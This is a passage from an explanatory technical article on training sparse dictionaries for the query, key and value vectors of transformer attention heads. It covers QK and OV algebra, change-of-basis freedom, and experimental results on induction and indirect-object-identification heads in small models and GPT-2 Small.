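# Separate sparse dictionaries for the queries, keys and values of attention heads

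## What does an attention head read from the residual stream?

A transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token position a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer reads from the vectors and adds its result back to them. The vector being updated at each position is called the residual stream. Layers are either multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately, or attention layers, which move information between positions using several attention heads in parallel.

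To study what these vectors represent, interpretability researchers often use a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions of which a few are enough to rebuild any one vector. Many such dictionaries describe the residual stream. But an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three different matrices to form queries, keys and values, and each matrix discards most of what the vector held. This is the reason for giving queries, keys and values their own dictionaries, or for decomposing the head's matrices directly.

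### One head, step by step

The design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017). One example is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still often study. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Its residual vectors have 768 entries, and each head's query, key and value vectors have 64.

Let q be the position where the head writes its output and k a position it may draw on (the same position or an earlier one), with residual vectors $x_q$ and $x_k$. The layer first normalises each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. This seems to complicate the algebra only slightly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that everything except the division folds into the neighbouring weight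 matrices, and the division only rescales the whole vector by a single number. From here on, x means the normalised vector, which is the starting point for all three readings.

The head now computes a query $W_Q x_q$, a key $W_K x_k$ and a value $W_V x_k$. Each matrix has 64 rows and 768 columns. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, which is 64 here:

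$$s_{qk} = \frac{(W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Dividing by 8, the square root of the head size of 64, keeps typical scores from growing with the size of the head. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance 64 and therefore a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

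The softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to q, because a language model must not use tokens it has yet to predict. A head "attends" to a position when that position's weight is large. Raising one position's score lowers the weight of every other position, so a score explains a weight only when considered together with the other scores.

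Finally, the head multiplies the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_k A_{qk} W_V x_k$, by an output matrix $W_O$ with 768 rows and 64 columns. It adds the result to the residual stream at position q. The original transformer stacks the results of all heads and applies a single output matrix, but this equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so each head can be studied on its own.

### The QK form and the OV map

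Queries and keys are only intermediate steps. Substituting them into the score gives

$$s_{qk} = \frac{x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

and the head's output at position q becomes

$$h_q = \sum_k A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

The numerator of the score is the QK form. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ is the OV map. Both $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$ are 768 by 768 matrices, but everything in them passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so neither can have a rank above 64. Put differently, each of the three readings ignores at least 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and nothing forces the three to ignore the same ones. (The query and key vectors themselves are less definite than the form they produce, since an invertible matrix can transform both together and leave every score unchanged.)

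The QK form is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of its two inputs when the other is fixed. Doubling $x_q$ doubles the score, and doubling both vectors quadruples it. If each vector is a sum of ten parts, the score is a sum of a hundred terms, one for every pair of parts. A part of $x_k$ therefore contributes to the score only in combination with something at the query position.

The OV map is simpler because it is linear in the residual stream once the attention pattern is fixed. The head as a whole is not linear, since the weights $A_{qk}$ depend on the residual stream through the softmax. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns forced. In the second run each head is a fixed weighted sum of fixed linear maps, so ten parts in $x_k$ give ten separate contributions to the output. *Automatically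 Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) builds a method on this split, tracing features through the OV map under a given pattern and then explaining the attention scores that mattered. A list of features can therefore explain what a head moves, but explaining where it attends requires a table of feature pairs.

Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. This adds a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that varies with the distance between the two tokens, but the OV matrix stays the same at every distance, as *RoVE* (2026) explains. GPT-2 instead adds position information to the residual stream at the start.

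### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

There is little reason to expect each of the 64 numbers in a key to mean something. The residual stream, queries, keys and values all lack a privileged basis, which means that no step in the architecture singles out their coordinates over any other set of axes. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead, and there may be more of these than there are dimensions.

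Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference matters less when features are rare, since they are seldom active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

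*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states that feature vectors have to overlap once the represented features outnumber the dimensions. That threshold is 64 features for a key and 768 for the residual stream it is computed from.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector a, computes a much longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds the vector from them. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, write out, the encoder and decoder are

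$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second term, the sum of the activations times a constant λ, penalizes using many features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary direction with length one. Without this constraint, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to match.

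In this literature, a "feature" is a dictionary entry, which consists of a direction and a rule for when it is active. The method cannot guarantee that these are the model's true features, because nobody knows those in advance and, as Makelov and colleagues stress, the training objective is only a proxy for finding them.

Two useful measures of a dictionary are L0, the average number of features active at one token position, and the share of dead features, which never activate on any text. A lower L0 makes the activations easier to interpret but usually makes the reconstruction less accurate. Dead features can waste much of a dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports MLP dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, in which fewer than half the features were active enough to interpret. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*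 (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used a "TopK" encoder that keeps only the k largest activations, which sets L0 directly and needs no sparsity penalty. Further changes left few dead features even in their largest dictionaries.

A small reconstruction error does not prove that a dictionary caught what matters to the model. The usual check is "loss recovered". Researchers measure the model's prediction loss three times: untouched, with the activation swapped for its reconstruction, and with the activation ablated (replaced by zero or by its average). Then

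$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

A score of one is perfect, and a score of zero is no better than ablation. The score depends heavily on how much ablation raises the loss. Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.1. If ablation raises it to 5.0, the dictionary scores 95%, but if ablation raises it only to 3.2, the dictionary scores 50%. Scores for the residual stream and for one head's keys are therefore not comparable, because ablating the whole residual stream ruins a model, while ablating one head's keys may barely raise the loss.

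Makelov and colleagues use a stricter pair of tests on a single task. They first check whether the model can still do the task with only the dictionary's reconstruction. They then remove the reconstruction, leaving only what the dictionary missed, and check whether the model fails. If it doesn't fail, the dictionary missed something useful.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts a different activation from the one it reads. It usually replaces an MLP layer, taking the layer's input and predicting its output through sparse features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, treat a transcoder's encoder as part of a replacement for the model's own computation, and an SAE's encoder as only a tool for inferring which features are active. A transcoder could also take in the residual vector and predict a head's query.

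### Two behaviours to test ideas on

Induction means continuing a repeated sequence. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The basic form takes two heads. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual vector at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before. A later induction head forms a query from the second "Aunt", matches it to the key at "Sally", and copies "Sally" through its OV map. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the identity of the attended token as "quite irrelevant" to where such a head attends. The head uses information about the previous token for its key and about the attended token itself for its value. Induction is more complicated in large models. When Kamath and colleagues traced the Aunt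 Sally example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the heads appeared to combine a search for names of aunts and uncles with a search for any name at all, so the identity of the attended token did matter there.

In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). John, who appears twice, is the subject (S). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model gives a higher probability to the IO name than to the S name on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, and they traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. In the last step, three name mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, attend from the end of the prompt to the IO name and copy it.

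Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, steer the name movers by writing a signal into the residual stream at the final position, and the name movers' queries read that signal. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with its counterpart from a sentence with unrelated names, attention shifted back towards the first "John". The signal encodes both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and position had more than twice the effect. The query therefore carries mostly information about position, while the value carries a name. But Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of head 10.0 represent both names as well as their order.

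In both behaviours, the information that directs attention is at least partly different from the information the head moves. This doesn't show that separate dictionaries are needed, because one dictionary trained on the residual stream could hold features for both. At "Sally", for example, the same residual vector contains "Aunt came before" and "this is Sally". The dictionary could have a feature for each, with $W_K$ reading the first and $W_V$ the second. Two separate questions remain. Do the features learned from queries and keys differ from those already in a residual-stream dictionary? And do they differ from the features learned from values?

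## Why could a head's features differ from those of the residual stream?

The phrase "what a head reads" is ambiguous as a description of what a dictionary captures. All 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small receive the same normalised residual vector, so a dictionary that reconstructs this vector is the same for every head in the layer.

Training produces a separate dictionary only when the target changes from the residual vector to something else, such as one head's query, key or value, its attention scores, or its attention pattern. The input can still be the residual vector, as in a transcoder, because a key dictionary is defined by being trained to reduce error in the key. Training on the residual vector counts errors equally in all 768 dimensions, while training on the key counts only errors in the 64 dimensions that $W_K$ keeps.

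### The residual dictionary already gives sparse keys

Suppose a residual-stream dictionary worked perfectly, so that $x = Df$, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and f is a sparse list of activations. Then

$$k = W_K x = (W_K D)\,f$$

The key is already a sparse sum. Its dictionary is $W_K D$, the old directions pushed forward through the key matrix, and its activations are the old activations. Nobody has to train anything. The same step gives $W_Q D$ for queries and $W_V D$ for values, and the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

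$$s_{qk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$$

A real dictionary also has an offset and a reconstruction error, which add their own terms. Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way, using SAEs trained on the residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise projects SAE directions into the next layer's query and key matrices to get the score between any two features. Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes heads as working with transformed copies of existing features. For instance, a previous-token head turns feature X into "the previous token was X". Each copy corresponds to one original, and Olah expects that its direction will often be a linear transformation of the original's. If so, a key dictionary may just be the residual dictionary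 in other coordinates.

A theorem from a different field bears on whether an SAE trained on keys from scratch would find the same features as the residual stream's. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) studied whether one brain region could recover another's sparse code from a compressed signal. Their compression matrix corresponds to $W_K$. Suppose that no two codes with at most r active features produce the same compressed vector, which they call the spark condition. Then, given enough data, any equally sparse code that reconstructs the compressed vectors exactly must be the original code, up to reordering and rescaling.

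They illustrate this with patches of natural images, compressed by a random matrix to half their size. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but when they correlated its activations with the original patches, the edge-like filters of ordinary sparse coding reappeared. So a key dictionary can look strange and still contain the residual stream's features. Comparing when features are active is therefore safer than comparing their directions.

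In a real head, though, the guarantee holds only when few features are active. The spark condition requires every set of 2r columns of $W_K D$ to be linearly independent, where r is the number of active features per position, so with 64-dimensional keys r can be at most 32. Practical recovery needs more dimensions, at least $C\,r\log(N/r)$, where N is the dictionary size and C is a constant. With C set to 1 for illustration and a dictionary of 24,576 features, 64 dimensions allow about eight active features per position. If the residual stream's dictionary uses several dozen, a key dictionary could be quite different.

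The limit is much looser for a whole layer. The 12 keys in a GPT-2 Small layer have 768 numbers in total, as many as the residual vector. If the stacked key matrix is invertible, the keys together preserve all the information in that vector.

### Merging, dropping and shorter codes

For a single head, pushing the dictionary forward can be wasteful in a few ways, and a small example shows most of them. Let the residual stream have three dimensions and three features, a, b and c, which are the three unit vectors. Their activations are never negative, and each feature is sometimes active alone. The residual vector is then $x = (f_a, f_b, f_c)$. The head has

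$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives

$$k = (f_a + f_b,\; f_c), \qquad v = (f_a,\; f_b)$$

The keys fill part of a plane, so a dictionary needs at least two entries to reconstruct them. The key lies along the first axis when only a or only b is active, and along the second when only c is active. To describe each of these keys with one feature, the dictionary must contain both axes. The best key dictionary therefore has two features, "a or b" with activation $f_a + f_b$ and "c" with activation $f_c$.

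The same reasoning gives different features for values. A position with only a has a value along the first axis, and a position with only b has one along the second. A position with only c has a value of zero, so it needs no feature. The best value dictionary therefore contains "a" and "b".

The number of active features each dictionary needs depends on what is present:

| Present in the residual stream | Residual dictionary | Key dictionary | Value dictionary |
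|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b and c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If each feature is active independently 10% of the time, the average L0 is 0.30 for the residual dictionary, 0.29 for the key dictionary and 0.20 for the value dictionary. Merging two features reduces the number of dictionary entries but hardly lowers L0, because rare features seldom coincide. Dropping a feature reduces both.

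The example also shows that comparing key and value dictionaries by cosine similarity can mislead, because their coordinates belong to different spaces. Both dictionaries consist of (1,0) and (0,1), so the comparison would suggest that the head matches on exactly what it moves. Traced back to the residual stream, however, the first key feature reads the direction (1,1,0), while the first value feature reads (1,0,0).

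In this example, the head doesn't need its own dictionary to be accurate, because the pushed-forward dictionary rebuilds every key perfectly. Multiplying D by $W_K$, deleting the columns that become zero and merging the columns that coincide gives the key dictionary without training. D can't be recovered from the key dictionary in the same way, since nothing in the key distinguishes a from b. The smaller dictionary does allow a shorter explanation. If a head treats 20 query-side features alike and 50 key-side features alike, an explanation using the pushed-forward features has 1,000 equal feature pairs where one would do. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found something close to merging in one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

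A task that separates matching from copying shows why a head might drop information. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads on such a task. Each of 16 positions held two variables for matching and one of ten labels. The query input held the same two variables, written along different directions, and no label. The head had to find the matching position and output its label. It needed the matching variables only for the attention score and the label only for the output. In most settings the heads reached 99% accuracy.

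Lee and colleagues found that when one of these heads had enough dimensions for both matching variables, each coordinate on the query side interacted mainly with its counterpart on the key side. When the head had too few dimensions, different coordinates also interacted, because the head had compressed both variables into a smaller space.

A key can also have a shorter code when no single feature merges with another. If we add a fourth residual feature, d, whose key is (1,1), then a position with a and c active at strength one has the same key as a position with d alone, so one key feature can replace two residual features. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of 64-dimensional vectors with non-negative weights can be rewritten as such a sum of at most 64 of them. So if a residual dictionary uses 100 features at a position, a 64-dimensional key always has a shorter code, though that code may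 not correspond to anything the model uses.

So far we have assumed a perfect residual dictionary, but real ones leave an error e, which adds $W_K e$ to the key. Suppose a dictionary explains 99% of the residual stream's variance, and the 64 dimensions that one head reads hold 2% of that variance. If the missing 1% lies in those dimensions, the dictionary has lost half of the variance the head reads. This seems to be a better practical reason for training on keys than merging or dropping is, because multiplying matrices afterwards can't recover the loss.

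### Keys have no fixed coordinates

Training on keys brings a difficulty that the residual stream doesn't have. Let A be any invertible 64 by 64 matrix, and replace $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top}W_K$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

$$(AW_Q x_q)\cdot(A^{-\top}W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} W_K x_k = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_k$$

Every score stays the same, although every query and key may have changed. This is the change-of-basis freedom. If the head adds learned offsets to its queries and keys, as GPT-2 does, the offsets must change along with the matrices. Values and outputs have a similar freedom, since replacing $W_V$ by $CW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O C^{-1}$ leaves the OV map unchanged for any invertible $C$.

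Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts $64^2 = 4{,}096$ degrees of freedom in the query and key weights of a head of size 64 that don't affect what the head computes. In GPT-2 Small, that is only about 4% of the 98,304 weights in the head's query and key matrices, but it is enough to put a key in any coordinates.

Squared reconstruction error depends on the coordinates used for queries and keys. Multiplying one key coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching query coordinate by 10 leaves their product, and so every attention score, unchanged. But an error in that key coordinate becomes ten times as large, and its square 100 times as large. If a key's reconstruction misses by 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09, nearly all from the second. After the first coordinate is multiplied by 10, the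 squared error is 1 + 0.09, nearly all from the first. An SAE with a limited number of features would now allocate them differently, although the model's computation is the same. The sparsity penalty also becomes ten times weaker relative to the error along the rescaled coordinate, because with dictionary directions of fixed length, activations there grow tenfold while squared errors grow a hundredfold.

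Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that only rotations and reflections preserve the squared error of every reconstruction, while the architecture allows many other transformations. The lengths of keys and the angles between them are therefore properties of one particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes. The residual stream is unaffected because A acts only inside the head.

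Exact merging and exact dropping, as in the merging example, persist under a change of basis. If $W_K a = W_K b$, multiplying both sides by any matrix keeps them equal, and a feature that $W_K$ maps to zero stays at zero. Near-merging may not persist, because two projected features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 in one basis can have a similarity of 0.5 in another.

One fair objection is that training produces one specific $W_K$, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but want evidence that the geometry is stable across training runs before anyone draws a wider conclusion from it. There is also a limit to how unevenly real key matrices stretch different directions. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction it doesn't discard. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*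 reports that this number is below 1,000, and usually much smaller, for the query and key matrices of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. But even a ratio of 30 makes some errors count 900 times as much as others.

The dependence on coordinates can be removed by measuring errors through their effects. Yao and colleagues propose a distance between two keys that depends on the queries that actually occur:

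$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = (k_1 - k_2)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1 - k_2)$$

This is the average squared change in the unscaled score when one key replaces the other, so it does not depend on the choice of A. It was devised to judge which stored keys a model can discard, but it would serve as a training loss if $k_1$ and $k_2$ were a key and its reconstruction. The remedy for values is simpler, because multiplying the error by $W_O$ before squaring it removes the dependence on C.

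Rotary position embeddings restrict the freedom without ending it. The rotation they put between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, written $R(\tau)$ for tokens at distance $\tau$, turns each of 32 two-dimensional planes at its own rate. A leaves the scores unchanged only if

$$A^\top R(\tau) A^{-\top} = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

That means A must commute with all the rotations. When the rates differ, the only matrices that commute with them all are those that rotate and rescale each plane separately, which leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from reordering the heads and some exceptional weights, this is the only freedom left between queries and keys. The freedom between values and outputs is unaffected, since no rotation comes between them. The factor of 10 is also still allowed, provided it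 applies to both coordinates of a plane. An SAE trained on the keys of a rotary model can therefore still change when the model's function doesn't.

### Variance that cannot change the attention pattern

Even the best measure of error on the scores would be too strict, because the softmax discards pattern-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in queries and keys that leave the attention weights the same or nearly the same.

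Some of it cancels exactly. Adding the same constant c to every score at one query position multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^c$, and the weights don't move. This is why Morrow finds that a learned offset in the keys has no effect: it adds the same amount to the score of every position. The same holds for anything that all the keys in a text share. If every token of a French text carries "this is French" in its key with equal strength, that component cannot influence where the head attends within the text. A key SAE would still have to rebuild it. (With rotary embeddings the cancellation fails, because the rotation makes a shared component contribute differently at different distances.)

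Other variance matters too little to notice. Suppose three positions have scores of 10, 2 and 0. Their weights are about 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00005. Lowering the middle score from 2 to 0 moves less than 0.03% of the attention, although the change in the key may be large. More generally, a small change in one position's score changes its weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial A_{qk}}{\partial s_{qk}} = A_{qk}(1 - A_{qk})$$

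A small change in a score changes the attention weight most when the weight is one half, and hardly at all when it is near zero or one. Most positions in a long text receive little attention from a given head, so much of the variation in keys may have little effect on the attention pattern. High variance is therefore a poor guide to importance. Luger and colleagues plot the main directions of variation in a head's queries and keys, and warn that behaviours can look well separated along directions that don't affect the score.

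An SAE that minimises squared error on keys uses features to represent all this variation. Training dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead would avoid much of the waste and remove the dependence on A.

Low scores can still matter, however, when many positions have them. If one position scores 10 and a thousand score 2, the thousand together receive about a quarter of the attention. If they all scored 0 instead, they would receive about 4%. The importance of a direction in key space also varies between sentences. A feature that separates two ignored positions in one sentence may determine which of two closely matched positions gets more attention in the next.

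Attention determines which errors in the values matter, even though no softmax follows them. An error e in the value at position k reaches the output at position q as $A_{qk}W_O e$. If a value SAE's training loss weights all positions equally, it penalizes an error on a token the head doesn't attend to as much as the same error on a token it copies.

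## What do sparse autoencoders find in query, key and value vectors?

The simplest way to give a head its own dictionaries is to run the model over a large body of text, record the head's queries or keys, and train an SAE on them. The method is the same as for any other activation, except that the vectors are shorter.

Eoin Farrell trained sparse autoencoders on the query, key and value vectors of attention heads in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, the write-up of a two-week project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The write-up is undated, but it follows the training setup of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), so it dates from 2023 or later. Farrell mostly chose heads whose behaviour researchers already understood, which made it possible to check whether the dictionaries' features matched that behaviour.

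### Two heads in a two-layer model

Farrell's first model, attn-only-2l, has two attention layers and no MLP layers. Head 0.3 is a previous-token head and head 1.6 is an induction head, so together they can continue a repeated sequence. The table shows results for both heads and for an induction head in GPT-2 Small, for which Farrell gives only query figures.

| Head | Vectors | L0 | Loss recovered | Live features | Dictionary size | Penalty λ |
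|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, two-layer model | queries | 5.2 | 97% | 250 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 0.3, two-layer model | keys | 4.3 | 92% | 256 | 256 | 0.03 |
| 1.6, two-layer model | queries | 110 | 99.2% | 1,050 | 8,192 | 0.001 |
| 1.6, two-layer model | keys | 92 | 88% | 215 | 8,192 | 0.01 |
| 5.1, GPT-2 Small | queries | 91 | 97.6% | 800 | 8,192 | 0.01 |

In the previous-token head, almost every feature stands for one position in the text. The training texts were 128 tokens long, and the SAEs recovered more than 120 of those positions. For each feature, Farrell collected the 2,000 tokens, out of 500,000, that activated it most. For most features, all 2,000 came from a single position. Some features covered two neighbouring positions, and about ten did not depend on position at all.

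The query feature for position 40 has a large dot product with the key feature for position 39, and the same pattern holds for nearly the whole text. The feature pairs therefore show that the head attends to the previous position. The features also align with the model's positional embeddings, the vectors it adds to the residual stream to mark each position. Here the SAEs seem to have only recovered features that were already in the residual stream, after projection by $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

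The few features that don't depend on position are more curious. One key feature activates on fragments that begin words and usually come before a vowel, such as "qu", "scr" and "gr". The query feature with the largest dot product with it activates on endings such as "ist", "er" and "ian", so the head apparently also helps to join the pieces of a word. Farrell points out that one could probably find this in such a small model without an SAE, by computing the attention score between every pair of tokens.

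In the induction head, query features usually activate on a token X and key features on the token after X, as expected for this type of head. X is either a common token or a group of related, rarer tokens. For example, one query feature activates on an opening bracket, and another on both "home" and "space". One key feature activates after a comma, and another after "is", "are" or "become".

Farrell tested this by intervening on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after the final "D" an induction head should attend to the earlier "urs" and predict it again. The unmodified model gives "urs" a probability of 0.89. With the head's queries and keys replaced by their reconstructions, the probability is 0.88. Farrell then edited the features of the key at "urs":

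| Features kept in the key | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
| All except "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| Only "I follow D" | 0.78 |

Removing one feature cut the probability by a factor of 110, while removing all the others lowered it by about a tenth. A second test used 50 random tokens repeated twice, with "D" as the thirtieth. Subtracting "I follow D" from the keys of the first copy hurt induction on "D" much more than on the other tokens. On this text, however, keeping just this feature worked well only after Farrell scaled it up fivefold.

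This is good evidence that the label describes what the feature does. It is less clear that the dictionary as a whole is sparse. This model's heads have 64 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem 64 suitable features would always be enough to reconstruct a vector, and an SAE that uses 92 or 110 isn't finding a short description. Farrell thinks L0 can be misleading, because one or two strong features may have most of the effect while dozens of weak ones hardly matter. The weak ones may be reconstructing variance that doesn't affect the attention pattern.

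The random-token test also suggests that induction doesn't require a separate feature for each token. The key dictionary has only 215 live features, far fewer than the tokens in the model's vocabulary, yet induction on random tokens still works well with the reconstructions. Farrell attributes this to each feature covering several related tokens, which he says gives enough resolution. If so, many tokens must be identified by combinations of features, and "I follow D" may match a single token more closely than most features do.

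We don't know whether these features differ from those of the residual stream, because Farrell trained no residual-stream dictionary for comparison. The residual stream records both "the current token is D" and "the previous token was D". Farrell suggested checking whether the induction head's key features match the output of earlier previous-token heads, but did not do so.

### Weaker results in GPT-2 Small

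The same method did less well on GPT-2 Small. In the previous-token head 4.11, the features again mostly encode position, but each covers 10 to 20 positions. Only the first two positions reliably got clear features of their own. Farrell tried dictionaries of 128 to 16,384 features, sparsity penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, and up to 500 million training vectors, but never found features as sharp as those in the two-layer model. GPT-2 Small may not have such features. The reconstructed attention pattern was still good, so the broader features were enough for the head to attend to the previous token.

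The induction head 5.1 lost more. On the Dursley text it normally gives "urs" 0.63 of its attention, but with reconstructed vectors it gave only 0.13. The attention score for "urs" fell by about 2.4 relative to all other positions combined. This is a large error for an SAE whose query reconstructions recover 97.6% of the loss. (The attention figure seems to come from replacing both queries and keys, while the loss figure covers queries only.) The model still did very well on repeated random tokens, but Farrell notes that GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, so the others may have compensated.

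Dead features were the main practical obstacle. Often about 85% of a dictionary's features were dead, and avoiding this raised L0 to around 500. Resetting dead features during training helped more clearly with MLP layers, and with the concatenated outputs of a layer's heads, than with single heads. Farrell's suggestions included training the SAE to match attention scores or patterns instead of the vectors.

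Farrell also had the impression that SAEs are harder to train on keys than on queries, but the evidence is thin. In the induction head of the two-layer model, the key SAE has fewer live features and recovers less loss, but its sparsity penalty was ten times as large. The previous-token head is evidence for the opposite, since the table lists all 256 key features as alive and six query features as dead. Comparing the loss figures doesn't resolve the question either, because replacing queries and replacing keys may affect the loss by different amounts regardless of how good the SAEs are.

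Farrell looked only briefly at head 9.9, one of the name movers in the indirect object task, using dictionaries of 256 features. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the key at "Mary" had one main feature, which is active on first names. The query at the final "to" had five or six features. The strongest was active in texts where first names had already appeared, and two others looked positional. The strongest query feature and the first-name key feature had the largest dot product of any active pair at "Mary", but also at both occurrences of "John", so this pair can explain why the head attends to names but not why it prefers "Mary".

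### Building a dictionary from labels

Makelov and colleagues studied the same task in much more detail. They built a second kind of dictionary from labels so they could compare SAEs with it.

Each prompt in the task has three attributes: the IO name, the S name, and which of the two comes first. Take any location in the circuit, such as the queries of one head at the final token. The feature for "the IO name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

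$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\,a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\,] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The other features come from the same formula. The reconstruction of an activation is then the overall average plus three features, one per attribute:

$$\hat a = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Makelov and colleagues computed this supervised dictionary from averages over 20,000 prompts, without training. They computed one for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, at the token positions that matter. If an attribute isn't linearly encoded at a location, its features shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows, so the method doesn't produce spurious features. Plain averages work here because the three attributes vary independently across the prompts. For other tasks, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting the features by least squares.

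The choice of attributes still matters. Labelling prompts by the first, second and third name in the sentence instead gave poor reconstructions. The good reconstructions with IO, S and order are therefore evidence that the model represents something close to these three attributes, although other sets of labels might do equally well.

### Three tests, and a baseline of random directions

Makelov and colleagues trained two kinds of SAE at these locations. The task SAEs were trained only on prompts from the indirect object task and had 1,024 features. The web-text SAEs were trained on 250 million activations from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and had 8,192 features, 20% to 90% of them dead. Most of the web-text SAEs had an L0 between 2 and 12 and recovered 40% to 90% of the loss, relative to replacing the activation with its average. They are much sparser than Farrell's SAE for head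 5.1 and seem to be less accurate as a result.

The first test was whether the reconstructions are sufficient and necessary for the task. The supervised dictionaries did well, the task SAEs were clearly worse but still usable, and the web-text SAEs did worst.

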